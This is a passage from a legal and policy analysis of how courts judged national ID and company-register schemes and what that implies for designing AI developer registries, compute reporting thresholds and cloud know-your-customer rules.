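European companies can make more privacy arguments, and they can also invoke a general proportionality test. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. In 2010 the Court of Justice explained how far companies can use these articles, in a case about a website that named everyone who received EU farm subsidies. A farmer and a partnership named after its partners, Volker und Markus Schecke, brought the case. The court held that a legal person can rely on the two articles against such publication only to the extent that its official name identifies a human being. It struck down the publication rules for individuals because legislators had not considered less intrusive options, such as publishing only larger or more frequent payments, but it left the rules in place for legal persons.

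*Schecke* is the closest the case law comes to directly testing whether ID-style objections carry over to companies, because the same judges considered entries for both people and companies in the same database. Larkfield would lose with the objection that succeeded for a farmer. The General Data Protection Regulation makes a similar distinction. It covers a compliance officer's name and contact details, but not a company's name, legal form or contact details.

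Companies have stronger objections when officials come to collect their records. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose rulings guide how the Charter is interpreted, decided in 2002 that business premises can count as a "home". French inspectors had raided the offices of road-building firms and seized documents without a judge's authorisation, and one of the firms, Société Colas Est, won its case. Three Norwegian companies lost theirs in 2013, after tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server the companies shared with others. The court accepted that the demand interfered with the companies' rights but upheld it because of the safeguards, which required officials to seal the copy while the companies' complaint was pending and later destroy what they did not need.

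That judgment closely resembles *Whalen*, with a server in place of prescription forms, and it bears closely on any AI regulator who wants to copy a developer's files. The EU's own court issued a counterpart to *Patel* in 2020. Luxembourg had barred companies from going to court to challenge tax authorities' orders for information, and the judges held that whoever receives such an order must be able to contest it directly. They did not require the same for the people and firms whom the information concerns, who could rely on other remedies. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a cloud company could challenge an order for its customer files, while Larkfield, the customer, might have to wait.

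The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and property, including intellectual property (Article 17). Any limit on either must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate under Article 52. So a European developer can ask a court whether a less demanding registry would do, a question *Whalen* closed off in America. But it shouldn't expect a sympathetic answer. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld a rule that made Sky Österreich give rival broadcasters access for short news clips, at no more than the cost of providing it, even though Sky had paid for exclusive football rights. The judges said that a broad range of public interests can justify limiting the freedom to conduct a business.

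The most useful protection for companies may be Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to respect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk, protect what they obtain, and delete it once they no longer need it. A company can rely on those duties without having to show that the right to private life covers companies.

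## Legal authority and the steps required before launch

A company that can't claim a right to privacy can still challenge an official's demand for information on the grounds that no law authorizes it or that the government skipped steps the law required before launch. Judges tend to consider these questions early, so a government can lose before the court weighs the database's value against its harm. Courts ruled against ID schemes on such grounds in the Philippines, Kenya and the European Union, though the EU ruling left the scheme in effect. In India, a similar objection failed in 2018, but the Supreme Court has since doubted its own reasoning.

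This order suits challengers because a missing procedural step is easier to prove than a flaw in the policy itself. They can show that a ministry never wrote an impact assessment by requesting a copy, whereas showing that a photograph would work as well as a fingerprint takes expert evidence, most of which the ministry holds. Judges also find it easier to tell ministers to redo the process properly than to tell them that the policy is wrong. The drawback for challengers is that ministers often complete the process and then reintroduce the same fingerprint requirement.

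### A national ID created by administrative order

In December 1996 President Fidel Ramos of the Philippines issued Administrative Order No. 308, which set up a "National Computerized Identification Reference System". Everyone in the country would get a reference number tied to biometrics of some kind, and government agencies would use the number to link their files. No statute provided for the system. Senator Blas Ople sued in January 1997, the day after newspapers finished publishing the order. The Supreme Court suspended the scheme that April and struck it down in July 1998, by eight votes to six.

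In *Blas F. Ople vs. Ruben D. Torres* (1998), the Philippine government argued that the President could set up a national ID system by administrative order because he was only organising how his own agencies worked. The dissenters agreed that the order gave nobody a right and imposed no duty. Justice Reynato Puno, writing the main opinion of the Supreme Court of the Philippines, answered that people would need the card to get basic services, and that nobody can avoid dealing with the government. He concluded that the card was compulsory in practice, and that a system that changed citizens' position towards the state so much was a matter for Congress.

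Puno added that the order would have failed even if it had not needed a statute, because it did not specify which biometrics officials would take, who would control the data, or who could see it and why. The government replied that a committee had yet to write the rules. Puno held that the rules could not cure the defect, because the order left the committee free to decide almost everything. He also found that Ople had not sued too soon, since the social security agency had invited bids to make the cards before the newspapers had printed the order.

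The government also cited *Whalen v. Roe*, the New York prescription case. Puno distinguished it on procedural grounds, because New York's legislature had acted on the advice of a commission that held hearings, and had specified in the statute who could have access and what the penalties were.

At most five of the fourteen justices supported the opinion's well-known privacy reasoning. Justice Artemio Panganiban, joined by Justice Hilario Davide, voted against the order only because no statute authorized it, and reserved judgment on privacy. Justice Jose Vitug found it hard to assume in advance that the order would do harm.

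President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo issued a narrower order in 2005 that required agencies already issuing ID cards to adopt a common format and limited what they could record. The court upheld it the next year because those agencies already had the power to issue cards. Congress did not pass a statute creating a full national ID until August 2018, twenty years after *Ople*. That statute provides for fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, so *Ople* delayed the use of biometrics but did not prevent it.

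Together, the two Philippine cases give a fairly usable limit on what a president can order for compute registries. An American president could probably order the Commerce and Energy Departments to use one company identifier on forms they can already require. A new register of every large AI developer, with which Larkfield would have to file, looks much more like Ramos's order.

### India's money bill

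India's government took its ID programme further without a statute than Ramos did. It set up the Aadhaar authority by executive notification in January 2009 and kept enrolling people after a parliamentary committee rejected its first bill in 2011. By the time Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016, nearly a billion people had an Aadhaar number.

The government passed the Act as a money bill. Under Article 110 of the constitution, a money bill contains only provisions on listed financial subjects, such as taxes, public borrowing and spending from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account. The upper house, the Rajya Sabha, can only recommend changes to a money bill, and the lower house may ignore them. The Rajya Sabha recommended changes to the Aadhaar bill, and the lower house rejected them the same day. OrissaPOST's *Supreme Court to constitute seven-judge bench* (2023)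 reported that the government had apparently passed this and other laws as money bills to get around the upper house, where it lacked a majority.

In its 2018 judgment, the Supreme Court's majority accepted that the Aadhaar Act could be passed as a money bill. They held that its core was the section making Aadhaar a condition for subsidies and benefits paid from the Consolidated Fund, and that the rest was incidental. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented. He reasoned that an ID system with its own regulator, criminal penalties and a clause on private use (which the majority struck down) did more than spend public money, and he called its passage as a money bill "a fraud on the Constitution". He would have struck down the whole Act but let the government keep the data, unused, for a year while it sought a proper law. If no such law was passed, the government would have had to destroy the data.

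Chandrachud's view has gained some support since. In November 2019 another five-judge bench, hearing a case about tribunals, doubted the 2018 ruling and referred the money-bill question to seven judges, as ThePrint reported. Its main concern was that the 2018 majority had given little weight to the word "only". In January 2021 the court nevertheless refused, by four votes to one, to review the Aadhaar judgment. Chandrachud dissented again. He wanted to wait for the seven judges' decision, since they might reject the reasoning the court had left in place.

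The larger benches of India's Supreme Court have not yet ruled on the money bill question. The court scheduled hearings for early 2024 (Thomas, 2023, *Larger SC benches to hear money bill, other key cases*). Supreme Court Observer counted no Constitution Bench decisions between April and June 2026 and five seven-judge matters still pending.

It is hard to believe that any court would now order the deletion of 1.3 billion records. The shortcut has worked in that the system runs, but its legal basis is still open to challenge ten years later. American drafters face a similar temptation in budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass fiscal measures by a simple majority. The check comes earlier there, because Senate rules let any senator object to a provision whose budget effect is merely incidental. Charging filing fees would probably not be enough to get a registry through.

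### Kenya's missing framework and missing assessment

Kenya's government legislated for its ID scheme, Huduma Namba, but did so through an omnibus act of miscellaneous amendments in December 2018. By the end of January 2019, three groups of opponents had petitioned the High Court (Mutung'u and Satar, 2020, *Huduma Namba Judgement Summary*). Officials began collecting fingerprints and photographs nationwide that March, when Kenya had no data-protection statute. One came into force in November 2019, after the judges had heard the case but before they decided it.

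Kenya's High Court struck down the scheme's provisions on DNA and home coordinates. It let the rest stand conditionally, requiring the government to halt the scheme until an adequate legal and regulatory framework existed (Cullen, 2020, *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*). The court rejected the challengers' argument on consent, finding that people had given their data willingly, partly because an interim order had already barred officials from making registration mandatory (judgment published by Kenya Law, 2020).

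Kenya's interior minister announced the rollout of the national ID cards in November 2020. Section 31 of the new data protection act requires whoever runs a high-risk system to assess its necessity, risks and safeguards in writing before it starts, but nobody had done this for the cards. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, sued together with the scholar Yash Pal Ghai. The Data Commissioner, whose office enforces the act, argued that the act could not apply to data collected before it became law.

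In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya held that the Data Protection Act 2019 could apply to the Huduma Card rollout even though the ID program began before the act was passed. He reasoned that the constitution already protected privacy, so the act placed no new burden on the state. The government had chosen "to put the cart before the horse" and had to live with the result. He quashed the rollout and ordered a data protection impact assessment. Two applicants had brought the case, Yash Pal Ghai and the Katiba Institute. Ghai's claim failed because a person whose data is at stake must first complain to the Data Commissioner. The institute could go straight to court because it had no data in the system and so could not use that process. Ngaah also noted that another High Court bench had nullified the 2018 amending act behind the ID system, along with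 other laws that the National Assembly had passed without the Senate, and that the government had appealed.

An American group in the Katiba Institute's position would probably have lost. The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires federal agencies to assess the effect on privacy before they start collecting identifiable information. But when the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued a presidential commission that wanted voter records, a federal appeals court held in 2017 that the center could not enforce this requirement because it exists to protect the voters.

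Kenya replaced Huduma Namba with a new scheme, Maisha Namba, and made the same mistake. The High Court stopped it in December 2023 because the government had not done an assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. The court lifted that order in February 2024, but Justice Lawrence Mugambi stopped the scheme again on 25 July 2024, reasoning that the damage would be hard to undo if it later proved unconstitutional.

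Eighteen days later the judge reversed himself. He accepted that an earlier case had already settled the point, and he was persuaded that the halt was hurting very large numbers of people (Walter 2024, *Court overturns orders blocking Maisha Namba rollout*). Viral Tea's *High Court Allows Rollout Of Maisha Namba*, which is not a strong source, put the backlog at 1,215,095 cards on 31 July, growing by 10,000 a day. By July 2026 the government had reached 1.7 million Maisha cards (Diarra 2026, *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*).

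The August ruling is the most worrying one for a licensing scheme. The halt hurt people because the new card had become the only way to get an ID. If Larkfield needed a licence to release its model and a court suspended the licensing office, the law would need to establish whether Larkfield could release the model without a licence or had to wait. Legislators can settle this with one sentence in the statute. If they don't, a judge would have to choose between allowing an unlicensed release and halting releases across the industry, and Mugambi's second thoughts suggest that judges will go to great lengths to avoid a halt.

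### The wrong treaty article

The European Union may legislate only where a treaty article gives it the power, and that article also sets the procedure. In 2019 the EU required member states to store two fingerprints on the chip of every national identity card. It relied on Article 21(2), which concerns citizens' freedom to move and live in other member states. Under that article, the European Parliament and the governments, meeting as the Council, legislate together, and a qualified majority of governments is enough. Under Article 77(3), which deals specifically with passports and identity cards, every government must agree and Parliament is only consulted.

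Detlev Sieber, of the German campaign group Digitalcourage, asked the city of Wiesbaden in November 2021 for an identity card without fingerprints, and the city refused. The German court that heard the case doubted that the EU regulation requiring fingerprints was valid, and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In March 2024 the Court of Justice declared the regulation invalid because it rested on the wrong treaty article. It also considered privacy, and held that compulsory fingerprints on the card were compatible with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court kept the regulation in force until legislators replaced it, or until 31 December 2026 at the latest, to avoid voiding millions of cards.

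Sieber was right about the law but still had to give his fingerprints. heise online's *Wiesbaden Administrative Court* called the dismissal of his case a bitter setback. Biometric Update's *Fingerprint biometrics on ID cards legally invalid* reports that Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, saw some hope in the unanimity requirement and urged governments to drop the fingerprints.

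The Commission proposed a replacement regulation in July 2024, and no government blocked the fingerprint requirement for identity cards. Parliament gave its opinion in April 2025, by 377 votes to 279, but the opinion was only advisory, as Agence Europe's *MEPs forward their opinion to EU Council on strengthening identity cards* noted. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1208* (2025) followed on 12 June and kept the requirement for two fingerprints. Parliament, the only directly elected EU institution, therefore had less say under the correct procedure than under the one wrongly used before.

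The repair took fifteen months and changed little for cardholders, a milder outcome than Kenya's. The two courts' remedies explain most of the difference. The EU judges could uphold the substance of the rules and leave the cards working, while Ngaah was dealing with a system whose risks nobody had assessed.

In the EU case, the Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, said that the duty to carry out an impact assessment does not bind the EU legislature, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the opinion. The duty falls on whoever handles the data. Legislators can therefore create an AI registry without an assessment, but the office that runs it must do one before adding personal data that poses a high risk. Larkfield's entry, with a compliance officer's name and telephone number, would be very unlikely to pose a high risk, but a cloud provider's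 file on thousands of individual customers probably would.

### American compute rules made by executive action

Presidents and their departments made the American compute rules quickly, and their successors dropped them almost as quickly, without a court striking them down.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president steer industry towards military needs and collect information for that purpose. Companies had to start reporting within ninety days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to get tanks and steel produced, not to supervise commercial software. The courts never had to rule on that objection, because President Trump revoked the order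 on his first day back in office, before the department had finished its regulation.

The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers had a firmer legal basis. It stemmed from an order that Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, and it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate certain foreign transactions, and it expressly allows him to require people to keep records of them and report. The explicit wording matters because the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, which it never mentions. But a register built on the act could cover only dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and it would last only as long as each president renewed the emergency. The department took comments on the proposal and then took no further action.

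The AI Diffusion Rule had the best legal authority of the three, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but two days before then the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The text stayed in the federal regulations for another eighteen months, so exporters' lawyers had to advise on a rule that was formally binding but that the government had said it would not enforce. The department removed most of it in November 2026, when it issued a new rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

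The June 2026 order on testing models before release avoids the question of legal authority by making the testing voluntary. Puno's answer to the Philippine government applies fairly well here, because it depended on whether people could realistically refuse. A developer that saw the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models that same month might not feel free to refuse.

American courts do examine whether a supposedly voluntary request was coercive when speech is involved. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of objectionable books and asked for their cooperation, and police officers later visited to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. In 2024 it applied the same principle to a New York regulator whom the National Rifle Association accused of pressuring its insurers. Larkfield could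 use these cases only if it could show a threat and if releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. An informal request also leaves a court very little to examine, because there are no criteria, reasons or appealable decision on file.

### A statute that lost nearly all its filers

The Corporate Transparency Act is the best American evidence that a statute does not end a registry designer's legal worries. Congress passed it in January 2021, inside a defence bill, over President Trump's veto. It required most small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, who really owned them, so that criminals could not hide behind shell companies. FinCEN expected more than 32 million companies to file. The register opened in January 2024, and a wilful failure to file could bring daily fines and up to two years in prison.

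Litigation over the Corporate Transparency Act began before its register of company owners opened. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama held the act unconstitutional because, in his view, Congress's power over commerce did not extend to forming a company under state law. The ruling protected only the plaintiffs. On 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main filing deadline, a judge in Texas blocked the act nationwide. An appeals panel lifted that order on 23 December, and another panel restored it on the 26th. The Supreme Court lifted it again in January 2025, but a second Texas judge's order kept the filing requirement suspended until the middle of February. By then millions of owners had filed, and others had paid accountants several times for advice on whether they had to.

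The act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt classes of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest, if the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agree. In March 2025 the Treasury used this clause to exempt every company formed in the United States, which removed most of the reporting requirement the government had been defending. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to report, perhaps 12,000 a year. In December 2025 a federal appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling and upheld the act, but at the start of 2026 almost no companies had to comply with it.

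The constitutional attack would be weaker against an AI register, since a developer that spends billions and has customers in every state is clearly engaged in commerce. The exemption clause is the greater danger. Congress wrote it for marginal cases, but three officials used it to exempt the main group the law covered. The FRONTIER Act's list would be much easier to empty because it would have only a few dozen names. Drafters could cap the share of covered developers that a Secretary may exempt, or make each exemption expire after a year. They could also have the filings sent directly to Congress, so that it would notice if the filings stopped.

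### The order of steps, and its price

Each of these failures has a step that would have prevented it, and the steps have a natural order.

1. *Find the power.* Before anything else, drafters identify the statute or treaty article that covers this kind of record, choosing the specific one over the general one. Ramos had none, and the EU picked the wrong one.
2. *Pass the law as what it is.* Every chamber with a right to vote gets its vote. India's government avoided one house with a label, and Kenya's National Assembly simply left out the other.
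3. *Put the essentials in the act.* These are the fields, the purposes, the people with access, the penalties and the limits on exemptions. Officials can settle forms and technical thresholds later. This would have answered Puno's second objection, and a tight exemption clause would have protected the Corporate Transparency Act from its own administrators.
4. *Bring the safeguards into force.* Data-protection and security rules come before the first record, which is what the Kenyan court wanted in 2020.
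5. *Assess, and publish the assessment.* The office that will run the register writes it, since the duty is theirs. Kenya skipped this step twice.
6. *Collect.*

Before the last step, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires any U.S. agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or companies to publish notices for comment and get approval from the White House budget office. Until the agency does this, nobody can be punished for ignoring the form. An official in a hurry could easily miss this requirement, and a developer's lawyer would notice the mistake.

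The steps are slow, and the launches described above give some idea of how slow.

| Measure | From signing or adoption to first collection | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Huduma Namba | 3 months | Halted in 2020, card rollout quashed in 2021 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 3 months | Revoked after 15 months |
| Philippine ID statute of 2018 | 26 months | Still running |
| EU fingerprint regulation | 26 months | Invalid in 2024, kept in force and replaced |
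| Corporate Transparency Act | 36 months | Almost all companies exempted after 15 months |

The quick launches took three months and the careful ones took two to three years, not counting the time legislators spent on the bill. Five measures are too few to prove much, and the last row shows that a careful launch does not guarantee that a measure survives. But two to three years is a long time in AI. Larkfield's training run lasts about seventy days, so it could train several generations of models in that time. Even the SAFE AI Act's 18 months for most measures would be shorter than any of the three careful launches.

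Officials can avoid some of the delay by drafting the impact assessment, the security design and the forms while the bill is still in committee, as long as they collect no data. For a register of a few dozen companies, the assessment might take weeks. Assessing customer checks at every cloud provider would take far longer because they cover far more people, so it makes sense to launch the register without waiting for the checks.

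If the danger is urgent enough, a government will act before completing the required legal steps. Companies did submit reports under Executive Order 14110 for about a year, which no American bill has achieved. But a government can't count on a court to let a hasty scheme continue. The EU's judges gave legislators almost three years to repair the regulation, while the Philippine court froze Ramos's system within eleven weeks of Ople's petition.

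A short statute would be the better emergency measure. It could require developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, in confidence, to one named office, and could list the half-dozen fields they must fill in and the people allowed to read them. Larkfield would file a single page before its run. The statute could also expire after two years, and if Congress had not passed a fuller law by then, the office would have to delete the reports it held.

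## Who must register and what they must report

Even a one-page emergency filing needs rules on which companies must submit it and what they must report. The ID cases dealt with both questions, because a government can overreach by enrolling too many people or by collecting too much data from each of them.

### How courts judged breadth

Jamaica's 2017 national ID law required everyone in the country to enrol. Citizens would have needed an ID card to get government services, and businesses would have used it for customer checks. According to Biometric Update's *Jamaica’s Constitutional Court strikes down national biometric system*, Parliament had passed the law with 168 amendments, but the government had not yet decided which biometrics to use.

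All three judges found the law unconstitutional in April 2019. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes pointed out that an iris image can also reveal an illness. He also drew on Justice Chandrachud's Aadhaar dissent to reject a common defence of new databases, that the state already holds most of the information. Collecting the same facts again, linking them to a biometric and automating the search is a new intrusion that needs its own justification.

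In 2021 Parliament passed a replacement act that kept the national ID but made enrolment voluntary. Few people had objected to the ID itself. Julian Robinson, the opposition politician who brought the case, said he supported a national system, and three business associations urged the parties to agree on a new bill.

AI registries can't easily copy Jamaica's voluntary enrolment. Many Jamaicans will enrol by choice because an ID card is useful to them, whereas Larkfield gains almost nothing by registering. The developers officials most want to find are also the least likely to volunteer. Legislators could make registration valuable by barring businesses from using unregistered models, but then it would be voluntary only in name, as Justice Puno said of the Philippine card.

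In September 2005, Taiwan's Constitutional Court struck down a requirement that everyone aged 14 or over give fingerprints to get a new identity card (Interpretation No. 603). It had suspended the requirement in June, a month before the government planned to start issuing the cards. The Household Registration Act, which imposed the requirement, gave no purpose for the fingerprints. The government told the court that they would prevent fraud and help to identify unconscious patients, people with dementia who had wandered off, and unclaimed bodies. The judges did not think these uses justified fingerprinting the whole adult population. The ruling left open the possibility of mass fingerprinting if a statute named a compelling purpose, used means closely tied to it and prohibited other uses.

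A registry drafter could easily repeat Taiwan's mistake of not stating a specific purpose for collecting information. "Visibility into frontier AI" is a popular reason for an AI registry, but it doesn't specify how officials would use the information. A court applying Interpretation No. 603 would want to know which decision the information would inform, such as which models to test before release.

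In March 2026, the European Union's Court of Justice limited biometric collection from a much smaller group, criminal suspects. *Comdribus* (CJEU, 2026) concerned a French law under which police take fingerprints and photographs from people they reasonably suspect of an offence. EU law lets police process biometric data only where it is "strictly necessary", and the court held that reasonable suspicion does not establish this. Police therefore may not routinely collect biometrics from every suspect. The law must define specific purposes, and officers must assess each case and give reasons so that the suspect can contest the decision.

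Judges seem to tolerate a broad scheme when it collects little from each person and limits what the state can do with the data. In its 2024 identity-card ruling, the EU Court of Justice accepted compulsory fingerprints from a far larger group than criminal suspects. Those prints stay on the card's chip, and the stricter standard for police data did not apply. The number of people covered therefore doesn't explain the EU rulings.

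The judges in *Comdribus* also held that a state may convict someone for refusing to give fingerprints even if it never prosecutes the original offence, as long as the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate. By analogy, a regulator could fine Larkfield for failing to register a model that later turned out to be harmless. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10,000 a day would easily pass the proportionality test. It comes to $3.65 million over a year, about half of one per cent of Larkfield's annual AI spending, so the greater risk is that the fine is too small to work.

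In September 2026, Bangladesh's High Court rejected a challenge to the photograph on national identity cards. Sumaiya Ahmad Muna, who lives in Dhaka, had asked in 2022 for a card with biometric features but no photograph, whereas challengers usually object to the biometrics. The court had ordered the authorities to justify the photograph, but it has now discharged that order, so the cards keep their photographs. BSS's *HC discharges rule seeking photo-free biometric NID cards* (2026) reports the outcome without the judges' reasons, so the case is weak evidence. It does fit the general pattern that governments rarely lose cases over the most ordinary means of identification. The equivalent on an AI register would be a company's legal name.

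### What starts the duty to file

AI registries don't cover everyone, so their drafters have to choose which fact about a company, model or data centre triggers the duty to register.

| Rule | Trigger | When a company can know |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ operations, plus spending tiers | Before the training run |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations | Before the training run |
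| Secure AI Act (S.5061) | What the model can do | After testing it |
| November 2026 chip rule | 12,000,000 units of chip capacity supplied to certain foreign companies | When it knows who owns its customers |

The last of these is the only American trigger in force. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. In a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS held that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to a law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could therefore rent them in another country.

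BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a group of other countries. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems like those online shops use are exempt.

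"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the limit is about 760 H100s. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* rounds this to 750 and puts the limit for the newer B200 at about 330. If Larkfield's 50,000 chips were H100s, they would be 66 times the limit.

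A chip can perform more operations a second when each one uses fewer bits, and multiplying by the number of bits corrects for this imperfectly. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank IFP, notes that Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many 4-bit operations a second as 8-bit ones. Three times the speed at half the bits gives a TPP one and a half times as high, and the export rules use a chip's highest figure. IFP found no sign that leading developers were yet training at scale with 4-bit arithmetic. If they were not, the limit allows a third fewer B300s than it would if it counted the arithmetic developers actually use. Few legislators would notice the choice of which figure to count in a draft, but it changes who has to file.

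TPP measures the capacity of a group of chips, while the 10²⁶ threshold counts the operations they have performed. A customer using 760 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of that speed would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A customer could therefore exceed the chip rule's limit on its first day and never come near the FRONTIER Act's.

Both limits can be reasonable, because they serve different purposes. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from running powerful models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips are enough to run one. The exemption for recommendation systems also helps defend the rule against the objection that it is too broad, because it leaves out a common use that doesn't cause the harm BIS named.

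The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These reports and the licence applications may turn out to be the closest thing the United States has to a chip register, although they were not designed as one.

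### What a provider can count without looking inside

Cloud providers already hold the figures for a compute trigger, because they bill by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government set a threshold in total operations and have providers work out from their bills which customers exceed it. The sum is simple:

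operations = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

A cluster of 50,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second if a customer uses 40 per cent of its rated speed. It reaches 10²⁶ operations after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The provider bills the customer for about 69 million chip-hours without learning anything about the model, the data or the purpose of the work.

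The provider has also had to guess that the customer uses 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed. If it assumed full use, it would report the customer after 23 days, and if it assumed 20 per cent, after 116. Larkfield's seventy-day rental comes to 3 × 10²⁶ operations at full use and 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 40 per cent, so its provider would report it under either assumption. With half as many chips, Larkfield would exceed the reporting threshold only if its provider assumed full use. A statute should therefore fix the percentage. Otherwise, each provider will choose its own, and identical customers will be treated differently.

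An invoice doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or running one for customers. Egan and Heim set aside running finished models, but a popular chatbot can also use 69 million chip-hours. A report based on bills would therefore include companies that hadn't trained a large model. Officials would have to ask each company what it used the chips for, which is reasonable with a few dozen companies but would be a burden with thousands.

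Customer checks also don't cover developers that own their data centres, including several of the largest, because these developers have no provider to report them. Egan and Heim suggested that companies might have to keep similar records of their internal use, but left this for further work.

They argued for regulating rentals rather than sales mainly because a rental can end. A government can't recall a chip after export or control what its owner does with it, but a provider can cut off a customer at any time and can see how much computing power that customer uses. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they expected to push those customers towards other suppliers. The November rule partly follows their advice, since it doesn't cover smaller rentals and BIS will review licence applications case by case. Its practical effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

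### Whether a fixed threshold still finds the right models

Suppose a model registry exists to let officials examine the most dangerous models before release. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations passes the suitability step if it serves that aim. In 2023 it seemed fairly clear that the threshold did, because capability and compute had risen together for years and no known model had reached it.

Training compute is now a much less clear guide to who should register. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the paper's author and Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A registry that relied only on a 10²⁶ threshold would have missed most of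 that year's releases from a leading developer.

A registration threshold set at a fixed amount of compute will probably become less effective over time. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028. The threshold would then cover the developers that use the most compute but miss smaller companies that reach the same capability later with less.

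Judges would probably still find the threshold suitable, because a measure usually passes that step if it contributes something to its aim. A threshold of 10²⁶ catches the largest runs, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It would also alert officials to a company that nobody was watching. But a weak contribution hurts the government's case later, when a court weighs the benefit against the burden. In American speech cases, a law tends to look less like a serious attempt to solve a problem if it leaves out much of that problem. A developer in xAI's position could rely heavily on Kaplan's figures to make that argument.

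Kaplan's article also gives a reason for compulsory filing. He wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Officials relying on those estimates could have placed a model on the wrong side of the threshold with no way to find out. Only the developer knows the figure, and it doesn't have to disclose it unless a law requires it to.

To keep the registration threshold useful, Egan and Heim propose that the government reassess it periodically with industry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) recommends a threshold high enough to exclude the models of the day and low enough to cover the next generation. Either approach lets officials decide who must register, which was a large part of Puno's complaint about the Philippine order. Congress could address this by setting a starting threshold in the statute and letting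 officials change it only within a specified range.

The EU's approach is more flexible. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer can submit evidence that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The threshold gives companies advance warning, and individual decisions correct its mistakes in both directions. This is close to what the judges in *Comdribus* wanted from the police, though for companies it is a policy choice rather than a constitutional requirement. The Commission must give reasons for a designation, which the developer can contest, while applying the threshold takes only a calculation.

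Capability is in principle the better trigger for registration, since officials care about what a model can do. But by the time a company has tested for it, a thief could already steal the model. Tests also miss some abilities, and the company that runs them has a reason to prefer a low score.

A spending threshold is cruder than a compute threshold but gives steadier coverage. A company whose spending puts it on the FRONTIER Act's list stays there whether its next model takes 10²⁷ operations or 10²⁵. Anthropic would stay visible to regulators even though most of its 2026 models would escape a duty that applied only above 10²⁶. A determined company can avoid any trigger based on size, and legislators should expect some avoidance.

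These triggers have different weaknesses, so they work better together than alone. Spending could decide who is on the list, compute could give early warning of a large run, and test results could decide which models get a closer look. Similarly, under REACH, the EU chemicals law that McKernon and colleagues cite as a model, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports more than a tonne a year, and must supply more safety data as the tonnage rises.

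### What goes on the form

McKernon and colleagues proposed a registry that developers would fill in before deployment and confirm or update twice a year. They wanted it to be "minimal", based mostly on facts developers already have, and free of licensing conditions. Developers could group models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable members, so officials would not have to decide whether each retrained version is a new model.

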